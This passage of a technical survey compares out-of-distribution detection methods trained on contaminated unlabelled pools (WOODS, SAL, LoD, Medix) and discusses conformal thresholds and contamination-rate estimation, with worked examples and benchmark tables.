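4. If the network exceeds a limit by more than 0.05, also multiply that limit's β by a constant, such as 1.5.
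5. Return to step 2.

Suppose the smoothed false-alarm rate is 0.12, which exceeds the limit by u = 0.07, with λ = 0 and β = 1. The penalty is 0.0025. If λ rises by u, to 0.07, and β rises to 1.5, the penalty for the same excess is 0.0086 in the next pass, about 3.5 times as much. The penalty for a given excess keeps growing until the false-alarm rate returns to the limit. Outlier exposure instead gives the second loss a fixed weight, and the user has to find a good value by trial.

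### WOODS in the standard test

Katz-Samuels and colleagues split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 into two halves, one for the labelled set and one for the pool's inliers. The pool's outliers came from one of five sets: SVHN, the texture photographs in Textures, the scenes in Places365, a cropped version of LSUN, and a resized version of LSUN. The test outliers were different images from the same set. The table gives classification accuracy and FPR95 in percent, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and π = 0.1.

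| Method | SVHN | LSUN, cropped | LSUN, resized | Textures | Places365 | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no pool | 85.8 | 35.3 | 79.5 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 72.1 | 76.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 27.9 | 60.2 | 18.9 | 71.7 |
| WOODS | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 17.9 | 37.9 | 11.5 | 74.8 |
| WOODS-alt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 29.6 | 7.8 | 75.2 |

Even outlier exposure, which treats the whole pool as OOD although 90% of it is not, reduces the average from 72.1% without the pool to 18.9%. This works because the labelled images counteract the wrong signal from the pool's inliers, while nothing counteracts the signal from its outliers. However, outlier exposure is about four points less accurate than the ordinary classifier, while WOODS loses about one point.

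WOODS-alt replaces the energy score with the output of a small extra network. It does better here, but Katz-Samuels and colleagues do not expect it to do as well when the test outliers differ from those in the pool. The energy score already works to some extent without any pool, whereas the extra network starts from random guesses.

The researchers chose their training settings using validation data that included known outliers, which a user with an unlabelled pool would not have. They also describe a procedure that doesn't need known outliers. It sets each candidate model's threshold to accept 95% of clean data, then selects the model that accepts the smallest share of held-out pool data. At π = 0.1, a model with an FPR95 of 10% accepts 86.5% of the pool and one with an FPR95 of 20% accepts 87.5%. This ranks the two models correctly, but random variation can hide a difference of one percentage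 point or less if the held-out pool is small or π is low.

A second experiment varied π and drew all the pool's outliers from 300K Random Images, a large and varied collection. The next table gives FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as ID data. "Same set" means the test outliers also come from 300K Random Images, and "other sets" means the average over the five sets in the first table.

| π | Outlier exposure, same set | WOODS, same set | Outlier exposure, other sets | WOODS, other sets |
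|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.3 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 59.1 |
| 10% | 72.2 | 55.5 | 73.6 | 54.3 |
| 20% | 65.4 | 49.9 | 64.7 | 50.8 |
| 50% | 53.7 | 45.0 | 53.1 | 47.9 |
| 100% | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.0 | 46.6 |

Fewer outliers in the pool make the task harder, as the theory predicts. WOODS is much less sensitive to this than outlier exposure. Its advantage disappears when the pool contains only outliers, so it seems to come from how WOODS handles the inliers in the pool.

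The table also complicates the obvious explanation for the excellent results in the first experiment. At π = 0.1, FPR95 rises from 11.5% to 54.3% when the pool's outliers no longer come from the test set's source. But it is just as high, at 55.5%, when pool and test outliers both come from 300K Random Images. A shared source is therefore not enough. It helps most when the outliers are also alike, as house numbers are, so that the detector has only one new thing to recognise. (The second experiment trained for 50 passes instead of 100, which may account for a little of the difference.)

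### SAL: find the outliers by their gradients

SAL, short for "separate and learn", first classifies which pool inputs are outliers, which WOODS never does. Du and colleagues start from the observation that a classifier trained on clean data would have to change more to fit an outlier than to fit a typical ID image.

The gradient of the loss measures this change. The pool has no labels, so SAL uses the class that the classifier predicts. If the classifier gives that class probability p for an image, the gradient for the class's final-layer weights is (p − 1) times the image's features. The factor is −0.01 when p = 0.99 and −0.6 when p = 0.4, so the less certain prediction gives a gradient 60 times as long if the features have the same length.

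SAL works in six steps:

1. Train a classifier on the clean labelled set.
2. Compute the average gradient over that set, which serves as the reference.
3. Compute the gradient for every pool input and subtract the reference.
4. Find the top singular vector v of these differences. This is the direction, of length 1, along which the squared differences have the largest total.
5. Score each input by the square of its difference along v, and flag inputs that score above a threshold. The threshold can be set so that 95% of clean inputs fall below it.
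6. Train a detector to separate the clean set from the flagged inputs, while continuing to train the classifier.

Suppose that a classifier has only two weights, that the reference gradient is (0.2, 0.1), and that the pool contains six inputs:

| Pool input | Gradient | Minus reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlier | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.5, 0) | 0.16 |
| Inlier | (−0.3, 0.1) | (−0.5, 0) | 0.16 |
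| Inlier | (0.2, 0.6) | (0, 0.5) | 0.09 |
| Inlier | (0.2, −0.4) | (0, −0.5) | 0.09 |
| Outlier | (2.8, 3.3) | (2.6, 3.2) | 16 |
| Outlier | (4.0, 1.7) | (3.8, 1.6) | 16 |

The top singular vector is v = (0.8, 0.6), which points between the two outliers because their large gradients dominate the total. The first outlier's score is (2.6 × 0.8 + 3.2 × 0.6)² = 4² = 16. Any threshold between 0.16 and 16 separates the two groups.

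The same property can make SAL miss outliers. A third outlier that differs from the reference by (−1.8, 2.4) would lie three units away, six times as far as any inlier, but at a right angle to v. Adding it would not change v, and it would score 0. SAL should therefore work best when the outliers' gradients point roughly the same way. Du and colleagues reduce the problem by computing a separate reference and v for each predicted class, although a single v worked about as well in their tests. Using more singular vectors did not help either. On Textures, averaging the scores over six directions raised FPR95 from 5.73% to 7.78%. But each of these pools had outliers from a single dataset, where one direction is most likely to be enough.

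### What SAL gains, and where

SAL had a lower FPR95 than both versions of WOODS on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, but Du and colleagues compare it with a different version on each dataset. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and π = 0.1, SAL averaged 1.88%. The 7.80% they list for WOODS is the result for WOODS-alt, and the main version had 11.53%. With CIFAR-10, SAL reached 0.71%, and they compare it with the main version's 3.77% instead of WOODS-alt's 2.76%.

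Almost all of the improvement on CIFAR-100 comes from Places365, where FPR95 fell from 29.58% to 3.53%. WOODS-alt already performed nearly perfectly on SVHN and both versions of LSUN. SAL's classification accuracy was 73.7%, 1.5 points below that of WOODS-alt.

The choice of filter is crucial because a poor one discards the outliers most useful for training the detector. Replacing SAL's score with GradNorm, an earlier score based on the length of a gradient, raised average FPR95 to 23.84%, worse than outlier exposure, which does no filtering.

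Yet SAL's own filter makes many mistakes, as these results with CIFAR-100 and Textures show:

| π | Pool outliers missed | Pool inliers flagged | FPR95 of the final detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 3.1% | 5.77% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.7% | 5.73% |
| 50% | 20% | 4.7% | 5.64% |
| 90% | 26% | 4.8% | 5.88% |

In a pool of 10,000 with π = 0.05, the filter would flag about 315 outliers and 295 inliers, so nearly half of the flagged examples would be errors. These errors barely affect the final detector's performance. One explanation is that the flagged set acts as a new contaminated pool, in which the share of outliers has risen from 5% to about 52%. The detector compares this pool with clean data. In theory, this comparison can work without a pure set of outliers, and it works better when outliers are common. The theory does not apply exactly, because the flagged inliers are the ones that most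 resemble outliers, not a random sample. The detector may therefore learn to reject other inliers like them.

The second stage also corrects the filter's misses. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, scoring new images directly with the filter gave an FPR95 of 35.94% on Places365, ten times that of the trained detector. With examples of outliers to train on, the detector can learn features that the original classifier did not use.

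### What SAL's error bounds require

Du and colleagues prove bounds for both stages. They depend on these quantities:

- R* is the lowest classification loss that any network of the chosen kind can achieve on ID data.
- β₁ limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights change.
- ζ is a gap that separates the average gradient on the pool from the average gradient on ID data. The gap must hold for every classifier whose ID loss is below a set level.
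- T is the filter's threshold and M the largest possible score.

The theorem requires (1 − η)²ζ² > 8β₁R* for some η between 0 and 1. It also requires enough clean and pool data relative to d, the number of weights. With probability at least 0.9, the filter then satisfies

share of inliers flagged ≤ 8β₁R*/T + sampling error

share of outliers missed ≤ δ + sampling error

where δ = max(0, 1 − Δ/π)/(1 − T/M) and Δ = 0.98η²ζ² − 8β₁R*

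The first bound is small if the classifier can fit ID data almost perfectly. The second depends mainly on δ, and a further theorem states that η can be chosen to make δ zero if

ζ ≥ 2.011√(8β₁R*) + 1.011√π

For the final detector, the expected loss is at most the best achievable loss plus

3.5Lδ/(1 − δ) + 9(1 − π)Lβ₁R*/(π(1 − δ)T) + sampling error

where L is the largest possible loss for one input. This holds with probability at least 0.89 and needs still more data. If δ and R* are both close to zero, only the sampling error remains.

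The condition on ζ gets harder to meet as π falls, even though √π also falls. The pool's average gradient is a mixture, so if outliers and inliers have average gradients a distance D apart, the pool and the ID data are only πD apart. Ignoring R*, D must therefore be at least 1.011/√π, which is 1.4 at π = 0.5, 3.2 at π = 0.1 and 10 at π = 0.01.

To check the condition, Du and colleagues measured the gap with CIFAR-100 and Textures. At π = 0.5 it was 2.49, well above the required 0.71. But this calculation assumes that R* is negligible, and measuring the gap on trained networks cannot establish that it holds for every good classifier.

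Sampling error is the larger obstacle. It grows with √(d/n), where n is the number of clean images. Taking d as the number of weights in the network, about 2.2 million, and n as 25,000 gives a value of about 9.4, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. As with WOODS, the theory shows which factors make the task easier or harder but does not guarantee the reported results.

### LoD: deliberately mislabel the pool

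*LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) raises two objections to WOODS and SAL. The first is that they are biased towards ID data. SAL's filter relies on a classifier that has learned only the ID classes, so the classifier tends to assign outliers to one of those classes. The second is that the threshold is hard to choose without a sample of pure outliers.

Their method gives every pool input the same new label. If the clean data have K classes, the whole pool becomes class K + 1, and a network learns all K + 1 classes at once. The new label is right for outliers but wrong for inliers. For example, cats in the pool have the label K + 1, while cats in the clean set have the label "cat". The network cannot easily fit both labels, so its loss on the pool's cats stays high. Its loss on the outliers falls because nothing in the clean set conflicts with their label.

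LoD averages each pool input's loss over the course of training. It then uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the averages into two groups, and treats the group with the lower loss as outliers. In the pool-only setting, methods that rely on inlier priority do the opposite and treat a high loss as the sign of an outlier. LoD then trains the final detector much as SAL does.

LoD's filter is closely related to the density-ratio theory, although Geng and colleagues justify it with research on wrong labels. Their network in effect learns to tell pool inputs from clean ones. In the earlier example with π = 0.1, an ideal classifier gave the clearest inlier a 47% probability of coming from the pool, for a loss of −log 0.47, or about 0.75. An unmistakable outlier has a loss of zero. At π = 0.5 the inlier's loss rises to 1.10, which widens the gap between inliers and outliers.

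A large network can eventually memorise even wrong labels, which would lower the inliers' loss too. LoD therefore averages the loss over all of training instead of using its final value. Geng and colleagues expected memorisation to be slow when correctly labelled images dominate. Consistent with this, training for 500 passes instead of 100 lowered FPR95 on Textures from 4.79% to 3.60%.

They also found that the proportion of clean images in each batch matters. On Places365, FPR95 was 10.50% with one clean image for every six pool images and 3.34% with three clean images for every pool image. They attribute this to clean images reducing the share of wrong labels. However, the loss in their paper averages the clean and pool images separately, so the two groups have equal weight regardless of how many images each contains, and the explanation is incomplete.

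The formal result for LoD covers a linear classifier and two normally distributed classes. It shows that early in training, inliers have a higher loss than outliers on average. The losses of the two groups can still overlap, so the result does not bound the number of mistakes.

The claim that LoD needs no threshold is also only partly true. Dividing single numbers into two clusters with k-means is the same as placing a threshold halfway between the clusters' centres. K-means conveniently sets this threshold from the data, but it returns two clusters even if the pool is clean. SAL does not need outliers to set its threshold either, since it uses the clean set.

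In the standard test with CIFAR-100, Geng and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 1.63% for LoD at π = 0.1, against SAL's 1.88%. The lead is wider at π = 0.9, where LoD had 0.65% and SAL 1.75%. With so little room for improvement, they built harder tests in which inliers and outliers come from the same data set or from similar ones. They ran all the methods themselves and averaged the results over five random choices of classes. These are the FPR95 values at π = 0.1:

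| ID classes | Outlier classes | Outlier exposure | WOODS | SAL | LoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | The other 4 | 30.8 | 32.3 | 13.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | 10 from CIFAR-100 | 11.4 | 22.4 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | 50 from CIFAR-100 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| 20 from TinyImageNet | The other 180 | 82.3 | 74.6 | 48.4 | 47.6 |

LoD's advantage is large in the first three rows, which supports the objection about bias. SAL filters with a classifier whose training did not require it to distinguish, for example, trucks from cars if trucks are not an ID class. LoD's network has to learn this distinction while it filters. Unlike in the standard test, WOODS does no better than outlier exposure on average.

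In the last row, LoD and SAL both accept almost half of the outliers. LoD still ranks images better overall, with an AUROC of 91.6% against 86.7%. TinyImageNet has more ID classes, far more outlier classes and more varied images than CIFAR-10, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

### Medix: compare medians

Medix, by Abbas and colleagues, keeps SAL's gradients but replaces the singular vector with a median, taken separately for each weight. The idea is that the typical gradient in the pool moves away from the clean reference as outliers are added. In a preliminary test, the researchers added images of house numbers to a pool of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the distance between the pool's median gradient and the reference grew steadily.

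Medix looks for the part of the pool whose median gradient is closest to the clean average, and treats the rest as outliers. Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so the algorithm works in rounds:

1. For each remaining input, compute how much the distance to the reference would fall if that input were removed.
2. Remove the k inputs with the largest falls and add them to the list of outliers.
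3. Stop when no removal reduces the distance by more than a small amount ε, or after a set number of rounds.

Suppose there is one weight, the reference is 0.2, and the pool's gradients are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 5. The median is 0.3, which is 0.1 from the reference. Removing the outlier at 5 lowers the median to 0.25 and halves the distance, but so does removing the inlier at 0.4. The median depends on how many values lie on each side, not how far away they are, so for a single weight the method cannot distinguish a slightly high inlier from an extreme outlier. It has to rely on outliers being on the wrong side of the median for many weights at once.

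The median does protect the estimate of a typical gradient, whereas the mean of the five values in this example is 1.2, far from any inlier. A demonstration with artificial data raises doubts about whether this protection also helps to identify individual outliers. The inliers formed three groups with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, and the centre of the outliers was about 18 units from the nearest group. Almost any method should separate such data perfectly, but Abbas and colleagues report that Medix found only 87.5% of the outliers.

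The theory applies to the idealised filter discussed earlier, not to this algorithm. Its bound on the share of outliers missed contains the term (1 − π)/(2π), which is 4.5 at π = 0.1 and falls below 1 only when π exceeds one third. At the contamination rates most studies consider realistic, the bound therefore does not rule out the filter missing every outlier.

The experiments used π = 0.5. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, average FPR95 was 5.42% for Medix and 6.74% for WOODS, and with CIFAR-10 it was 0.80% and 3.40%. Abbas and colleagues left SAL, the method most similar to Medix, out of their main comparison. Geng and colleagues report 1.40% for SAL and 1.05% for LoD on CIFAR-100 at the same π and with the same five outlier sets. Their figures for WOODS and outlier exposure are identical to those of Abbas and colleagues, so the comparison seems fair, and Medix has the highest FPR95 of the three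 filters. Abbas and colleagues also chose k and ε to maximise detection performance, which requires known outliers.

They object that the WOODS and SAL experiments mix inliers and outliers in a set ratio within each batch, whereas a real data set is mixed at random as a whole. The set ratio matters little, since random batches from a mixed pool have nearly the same composition on average. However, WOODS also draws outliers afresh for every batch, so the network can train on far more of them than a fixed pool would contain. A pool with 25,000 inliers and π = 0.1 has about 2,800 outliers, but in the tests with 300K Random Images, WOODS could draw on about 200,000. Those results therefore apply more closely to a detector that learns from a constant stream of new inputs than to one that learns from a fixed data set.

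Geng and colleagues make a related complaint about the size of the random collection and use only 25,000 of its images. In their comparison, with CIFAR-10 as ID data, WOODS had an FPR95 of 9.8% on the five other test sets, compared with 9.6% before, so the supply of outliers may not matter much for this task.

### When test outliers come from elsewhere

The near-perfect scores all come from tests in which pool and test outliers share a source. Three of the methods also have results for tests with pool outliers from the random collection and test outliers from the five other sets. The table compares their average FPR95 at π = 0.1. The SAL figures are from Du and colleagues, and the LoD figures are from Geng and colleagues.

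| ID data | Method | Pool and test outliers from one source | Different sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WOODS | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SAL | 0.7 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LoD | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | WOODS | 11.5 | 54.3 |

SAL and LoD accept more than ten times as many outliers when the sources differ than when they match. Their relative lead over WOODS also shrinks. SAL accepts about a fifth as many outliers as WOODS when the sources match, but about four fifths as many when they differ.

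For a given score, a pool of unmatched outliers is still better than no pool. Without one, the energy score had an average FPR95 of 32.9% on CIFAR-10 and 72.1% on CIFAR-100. But two other detectors that use no pool did better on CIFAR-100 than WOODS with unmatched outliers. KNN+, which measures distances between features from contrastive training, had an average FPR95 of 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and 46.4% on CIFAR-100. ASH, which simplifies a trained network's internal activations, had 42.8% on CIFAR-100. They had some advantage, because detectors without a pool could train on all 50,000 labelled images instead of half. Even so, someone who expects unfamiliar kinds of outlier may gain more from labelling additional ID data than from collecting a pool.

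Du et al. and Geng et al. also tested a milder mismatch, with CIFAR-100 as ID data. The pool's outliers came from a cropped version of TinyImageNet and the test outliers from a resized version, or the reverse. SAL's FPR95 was 43.1% on the resized images and 19.3% on the cropped ones, and LoD's was 23.5% and 9.7%. The two versions show the same kinds of object, so the remaining difficulty may come largely from how the images were prepared.

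Results on Places365 also hint that detectors rely on such traces. CIFAR-100 includes classes such as forest, mountain, sea and bridge, which are also common subjects in a collection of scenes. A detector that judged only what an image shows would have to accept some Places365 images as ID. SAL accepted just 3.5% of them, probably because it learned to recognise something about the source itself, such as sharpness or the way the images were shrunk.

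Removing this shortcut makes the task much harder, even when the pool and test outliers match. When Du and colleagues used the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 as ID data and the other 50 as outliers, FPR95 was 29.7% for SAL and 41.3% for WOODS. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, it was 24.5% for SAL and 38.9% for WOODS. The 1.88% in the standard test is therefore a poor guide to how well SAL would detect, for example, a rare disease in scans from the same machine as the healthy ones.

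Detectors that recognise sources could also wrongly reject inliers that come from a different source than the clean data. In the standard tests, the pool's inliers and the clean data both come from CIFAR, but in use the pool's inliers might come from a different scanner, as in the earlier hospital example. Rejecting them would improve WOODS's training objective, which favours rejecting any pool input, while its limit on false alarms applies only to the clean set. Under LoD, their loss would be less likely to stay high, because the new label would no longer conflict with images that look the same. The standard tests would not reveal this failure, because their test inliers also come from CIFAR.

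## Setting the alarm threshold with contaminated data

A deployed detector needs a threshold for raising alarms as well as a good ranking. AUROC ignores the threshold, and FPR95 uses a threshold chosen with labelled test data. A user has to set the threshold from whatever data is available, which may also contain outliers. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that a threshold's false-alarm rate is usually unclear until the system is running. By then, frequent false alarms may have led staff to distrust it.

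### A threshold from 1,000 scores

Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 reference scans that it believes to be healthy. It wants false alarms on 5% of healthy scans, so it sets the threshold just below the 50 highest scores. But 30 of the scans show disease that nobody noticed. Assume that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for healthy scans and 3 for diseased ones. The detector's AUROC is then 98.3%, whatever the reference scans contain.

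With 1,000 healthy scans, the threshold would be about 1.64. In the contaminated set, about 26 of the 50 highest-scoring scans are diseased and 24 are healthy, so the threshold rises to 1.96. The table also gives the result for a 1% target.

| Target false-alarm rate | Reference scans | Threshold | Actual false-alarm rate | New outliers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All healthy | 1.64 | 5% | 9% |
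| 5% | 3% diseased | 1.96 | 2.5% | 15% |
| 1% | All healthy | 2.33 | 1% | 25% |
| 1% | 3% diseased | 3.46 | 0.03% | 68% |

At the 5% target, the detector misses 15 of every 100 new outliers instead of 9. At the 1% target, only ten reference scores can lie above the threshold, and nearly all of them belong to diseased scans. The detector then raises almost no false alarms, but it also loses most of its detections. Contamination distorts the threshold most when the target false-alarm rate is lower than the contamination rate.

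The opposite error is much smaller. If the 30 diseased scans all had low scores, the top 50 would all be healthy, and the false-alarm rate would be 50/970, or 5.2%. This is the highest rate the 30 hidden outliers could cause, even if someone chose them maliciously, because at most 50 healthy scans can be above the threshold.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal outlier detection turns this way of setting a threshold into a test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, developed its theory for testing many inputs at once. The basic procedure is:

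1. Train any detector on one part of the data.
2. Set aside n other inputs as a reference set and compute their OOD scores, s₁ to sₙ.
3. For a new input x, count the reference scores that are at least as high as s(x), and compute

   p(x) = (1 + that count)/(n + 1)

4. Raise an alarm if p(x) is at most α, the target false-alarm rate.

If 19 of 1,000 reference scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 20/1,001, or about 2%. This raises an alarm at α = 5% but not at α = 1%.

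An ID input raises an alarm with probability at most α, provided that it and the reference inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Araz and Spannowsky (2026) give a short proof in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*. If no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places when ranked with the 1,000 reference scores. An alarm at α = 5% requires one of the top 50 places, so its probability is 50/1,001, just under 5%. Ties can only make alarms rarer. The proof works for any detector, so even one that misses many outliers stays within the false-alarm limit.

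The guarantee holds on average over possible reference sets. For a particular set of 1,000 clean inputs, the actual false-alarm rate at α = 5% has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so 4% or 6% would not be unusual. With n reference inputs, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with fewer than 99 reference inputs can never raise an alarm at α = 1%.

A mismatch between the reference set and later ID data, such as a reference set from the wrong hospital, could cause many more false alarms than a few hidden outliers would. In a simulation without any outliers, Araz and Spannowsky rescaled the scores of new inliers by 25%, and the false-alarm rate rose to about 10% at a target of 5%. Weighting the reference scores to match the new distribution lowered the rate to about 4.5%, but they used the exact weights, which a user would have to estimate.

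Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If 10 of 1,000 new scans show disease, a detector that finds all 10 at α = 5% also raises about 50 false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses a stricter cut-off for the whole batch to keep the expected share of false alarms among all alarms below a chosen limit.

Detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently with such a cut-off. In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) simulated two detectors, each with an AUROC of 90%, using 1,000 clean reference scores and batches of 1,000 inputs, of which 5% were outliers. With the limit set at 10%, one detector found 49.5% of the outliers and the other found 0.02%. The better detector scores many outliers higher than almost any inlier. Under the assumed score distributions, it would catch about 56% of outliers at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, compared with 4%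 for the other. Hidden outliers in a reference set do the most damage at the top of the ranking, because they have the highest scores.

### What contaminated reference data costs

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied what happens when the reference set contains n₀ inliers and n₁ outliers. They prove that the false-alarm rate is at most

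α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

where F is the expected share of the reference outliers that score at or below the threshold. In the hospital example, F is about 0.15, and the formula gives 0.05 − (30/971) × 0.80, or 2.5%, the same as in the table. The test is too cautious whenever F is below 1 − α, so at a 5% target it is enough that more than 5% of the hidden outliers lie above the threshold. Any detector that ranks these outliers better than chance near the threshold should meet this condition.

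Araz and Spannowsky describe this behaviour as failing safe, but warn that the false-alarm rate can exceed α if the outliers are adversarial, have low scores, or also contaminate the detector's training data. The counting argument from the hospital example limits the excess in all three cases, provided that the reference inputs were not used in training. With 3% contamination and a 5% target, the false-alarm rate is at most 5.2%. Contaminated training data can still make the detector miss more outliers.

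Bashari and colleagues measured the loss on three tabular data sets and in six image tests, which used CIFAR-10 as ID data and outliers from MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365, TinyImageNet or CIFAR-100. Each image test had 2,000 training images and 3,000 reference images, contaminated at the same rate. They averaged the results over 100 random splits.

The table compares the contaminated reference set with one that contains only its inliers, and with two cleaned versions. Naive-Trim deletes the highest-scoring inputs without checking whether they are outliers, and the share it deletes equals the true contamination rate. Label-Trim has a person check the m highest-scoring inputs and deletes only the confirmed outliers. Each entry is the share of new outliers detected at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, averaged over the six image tests, with the actual false-alarm rate in brackets.

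| Reference set | 1% contamination | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 21% (0.8%) | 16% (0.5%) | 12% (0.4%) |
| Inliers only | 25% (1.0%) | 25% (1.0%) | 24% (0.9%) |
| Naive-Trim | 34% (1.7%) | 44% (2.7%) | 50% (3.6%) |
| Label-Trim, m = 50 | 25% (1.0%) | 24% (1.0%) | 22% (0.8%) |

At 5% contamination, the hidden outliers in the reference set halve the number of detections. The detector's training data was contaminated too, but when the reference set contains only inliers, the detection rate hardly changes as contamination rises. Nearly all the harm in these tests therefore comes from the threshold. This detector used a pretrained network and took only an activation cut-off from the contaminated training set, so the result may not hold for detectors that learn more from the pool.

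Naive-Trim's high detection rates are misleading because its false-alarm rate can reach 3.6 times the user's target. It removes the right number of inputs, but some are high-scoring inliers, and without them the threshold is too low. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trims without labels, removing the top 2% of reference scores because traffic anomalies rarely exceed that share. Its bound on the false-alarm rate is the target rate α plus the trimmed share plus the contamination rate. If α is 1% and the other two are 2% each, the bound is 5%.

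Label-Trim avoids this problem because it keeps every inlier that the reviewer recognises. At 5% contamination, the reference set contains 150 outliers, so 50 checks can remove at most a third of them. Those checks still recover about four fifths of the lost detections, because the highest-scoring outliers are the ones that distort a strict threshold. In the hospital example, checking the 50 highest-scoring scans would find about 26 of the 30 diseased ones. At a 5% target, the threshold would fall from 1.96 to 1.66, and the detector would miss 9% of new outliers, almost the same share as with a clean set.

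Bashari and colleagues also tried using the 50 labels on randomly chosen reference inputs and keeping only the inliers. At a target of 1%, this detects nothing, because the smallest possible p-value with 50 inputs is 1/51, or about 2%. A large, partly cleaned set is therefore more useful for a strict threshold than a very small clean one. On space-shuttle measurements with 3% contamination and a 2% target, Label-Trim with 40 to 50 labels detected almost as many outliers as an inlier-only set did.

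The Label-Trim theorem bounds the false-alarm rate by α + 1/(n₀ + 1), minus a term for the outliers that remain, when the number of checks, m, is at most α(n + 1). At a 1% target with 3,000 reference images, that limit is 30 checks, so the theorem does not cover the results in the table, but the counting argument does. If the reviewer removes only true outliers, all the inliers remain, so the false-alarm rate is at most α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1), however many inputs the reviewer checks. For the tests with 5% contamination, this bound is 1.05%.

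Both guarantees assume correct labels. If a reviewer misses a subtle tumour, the threshold stays too high. If the reviewer mistakes an unusual healthy scan for a diseased one, removing that inlier makes false alarms more likely, as it does in Naive-Trim.

### Estimating how many inputs to flag

Many users set the threshold by estimating π, the fraction of outliers in the pool, and flagging that share of the pool. If every outlier ranks above every inlier, an estimate π̂ that is too high flags a share (π̂ − π)/(1 − π) of the inliers, and one that is too low misses a share (π − π̂)/π of the outliers. When π is small, even a small absolute error in π̂ matters.

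Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, combined the scores of ten detectors to estimate π on 22 data sets. Their estimates were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, less than those of any of the 21 other methods they tested. In a pool of 1,000 inputs with 30 outliers, a threshold based on an estimate 2.6 points too high would flag 26 inliers along with the 30 outliers, so almost half of the alarms would be false. If the estimate were 2.6 points too low, the threshold would flag only four of the 30 outliers.

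When the ranking of outliers is imperfect, even the exact contamination rate π does not always give the best threshold. In a quarter of cases, Perini and colleagues got a higher F1 with their estimate of π than with its true value. Naive-Trim used the exact rate but still failed to keep false alarms at the target.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *FlexUOD*, estimate π by comparing two ways of scoring the same pool. Their method looks for outliers within the pool and needs no training beyond a pretrained network that supplies the features:

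1. Score each image by its distance from the mean of the pool. This works best when there are few outliers, because the mean is then close to that of the inliers.
2. Treat images whose scores are well above the median as suspected outliers. Subtract their mean from every image's features, scale the results to length 1, and compute a second distance score. This score works well only when there are enough real outliers among the suspects.
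3. Compute φ, the absolute value of Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of scores. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.
4. Use φ as the estimate of π. Rank the images by the first score if φ is below 0.1, by the second if it is above 0.3, and by the sum of the two, rescaled to a common range, if it lies between.
5. Flag the share φ of the pool with the highest scores.

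The reasoning is that with few outliers the second ranking is poor and differs from the first, whereas with many outliers both are good and therefore agree. This explains why φ should rise with π, but not why the two should be equal. If both scores ranked every outlier above every inlier but otherwise ordered the images randomly and independently, their correlation would be 3π(1 − π), which is 14% when π = 5% and 63% when π = 30%. For φ to match π, the second score has to be imperfect by the right amount, and whether it is could change with different features or outliers. Liu and colleagues call the estimate heuristic.

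The estimate φ was close to the true outlier rate π in the examples the paper shows. When the true rate was 5%, φ was 5.7%, while two standard threshold methods gave 15.2% and 29.4%. When it was 30%, φ was 29.1%, and the other two gave 15.9% and 12.4%. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the paper describes the relationship between φ and π as "quasi-linear" for rates up to 50%. If a pool of 10,000 contained 5% outliers and was ranked perfectly, an estimate of 5.7% would flag all 500 outliers and 70 inliers. An estimate of 29.4% would flag 2,440 inliers.

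FlexUOD ranked images well, but its final thresholds still led to many wrong decisions. Its AUROC, averaged over contamination rates from 1 to 50% and two pretrained networks, was 98.0% on STL-10 and 94.2% on CIFAR-10. Its F1 was 0.687 on STL-10 and 0.645 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.660 and 0.601 for the best of 12 other threshold methods. However, F1 is also naturally lower when outliers are rare.

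Only one of the six contamination rates in the main tests was below 10%, so the tests provide little evidence about pools with a few per cent of outliers, where errors in π matter most. The outliers also came from all the other classes of each data set, and a compact group of similar outliers might affect the two scores differently. Any estimate of π from the pool alone, including φ and that of Li, Kang and Kim, depends on assumptions about the outliers. φ is zero only if the two rankings are completely uncorrelated, so the method will usually flag some inliers even in a clean pool.

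A rough estimate of φ is enough to choose between the two scores. When Liu and colleagues replaced the cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.3 with nine other pairs, AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed between 93.4% and 94.6%. The alarm threshold is more sensitive to errors in φ, because each extra percentage point flags another 1% of the pool.

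## Evidence from pools that were contaminated naturally

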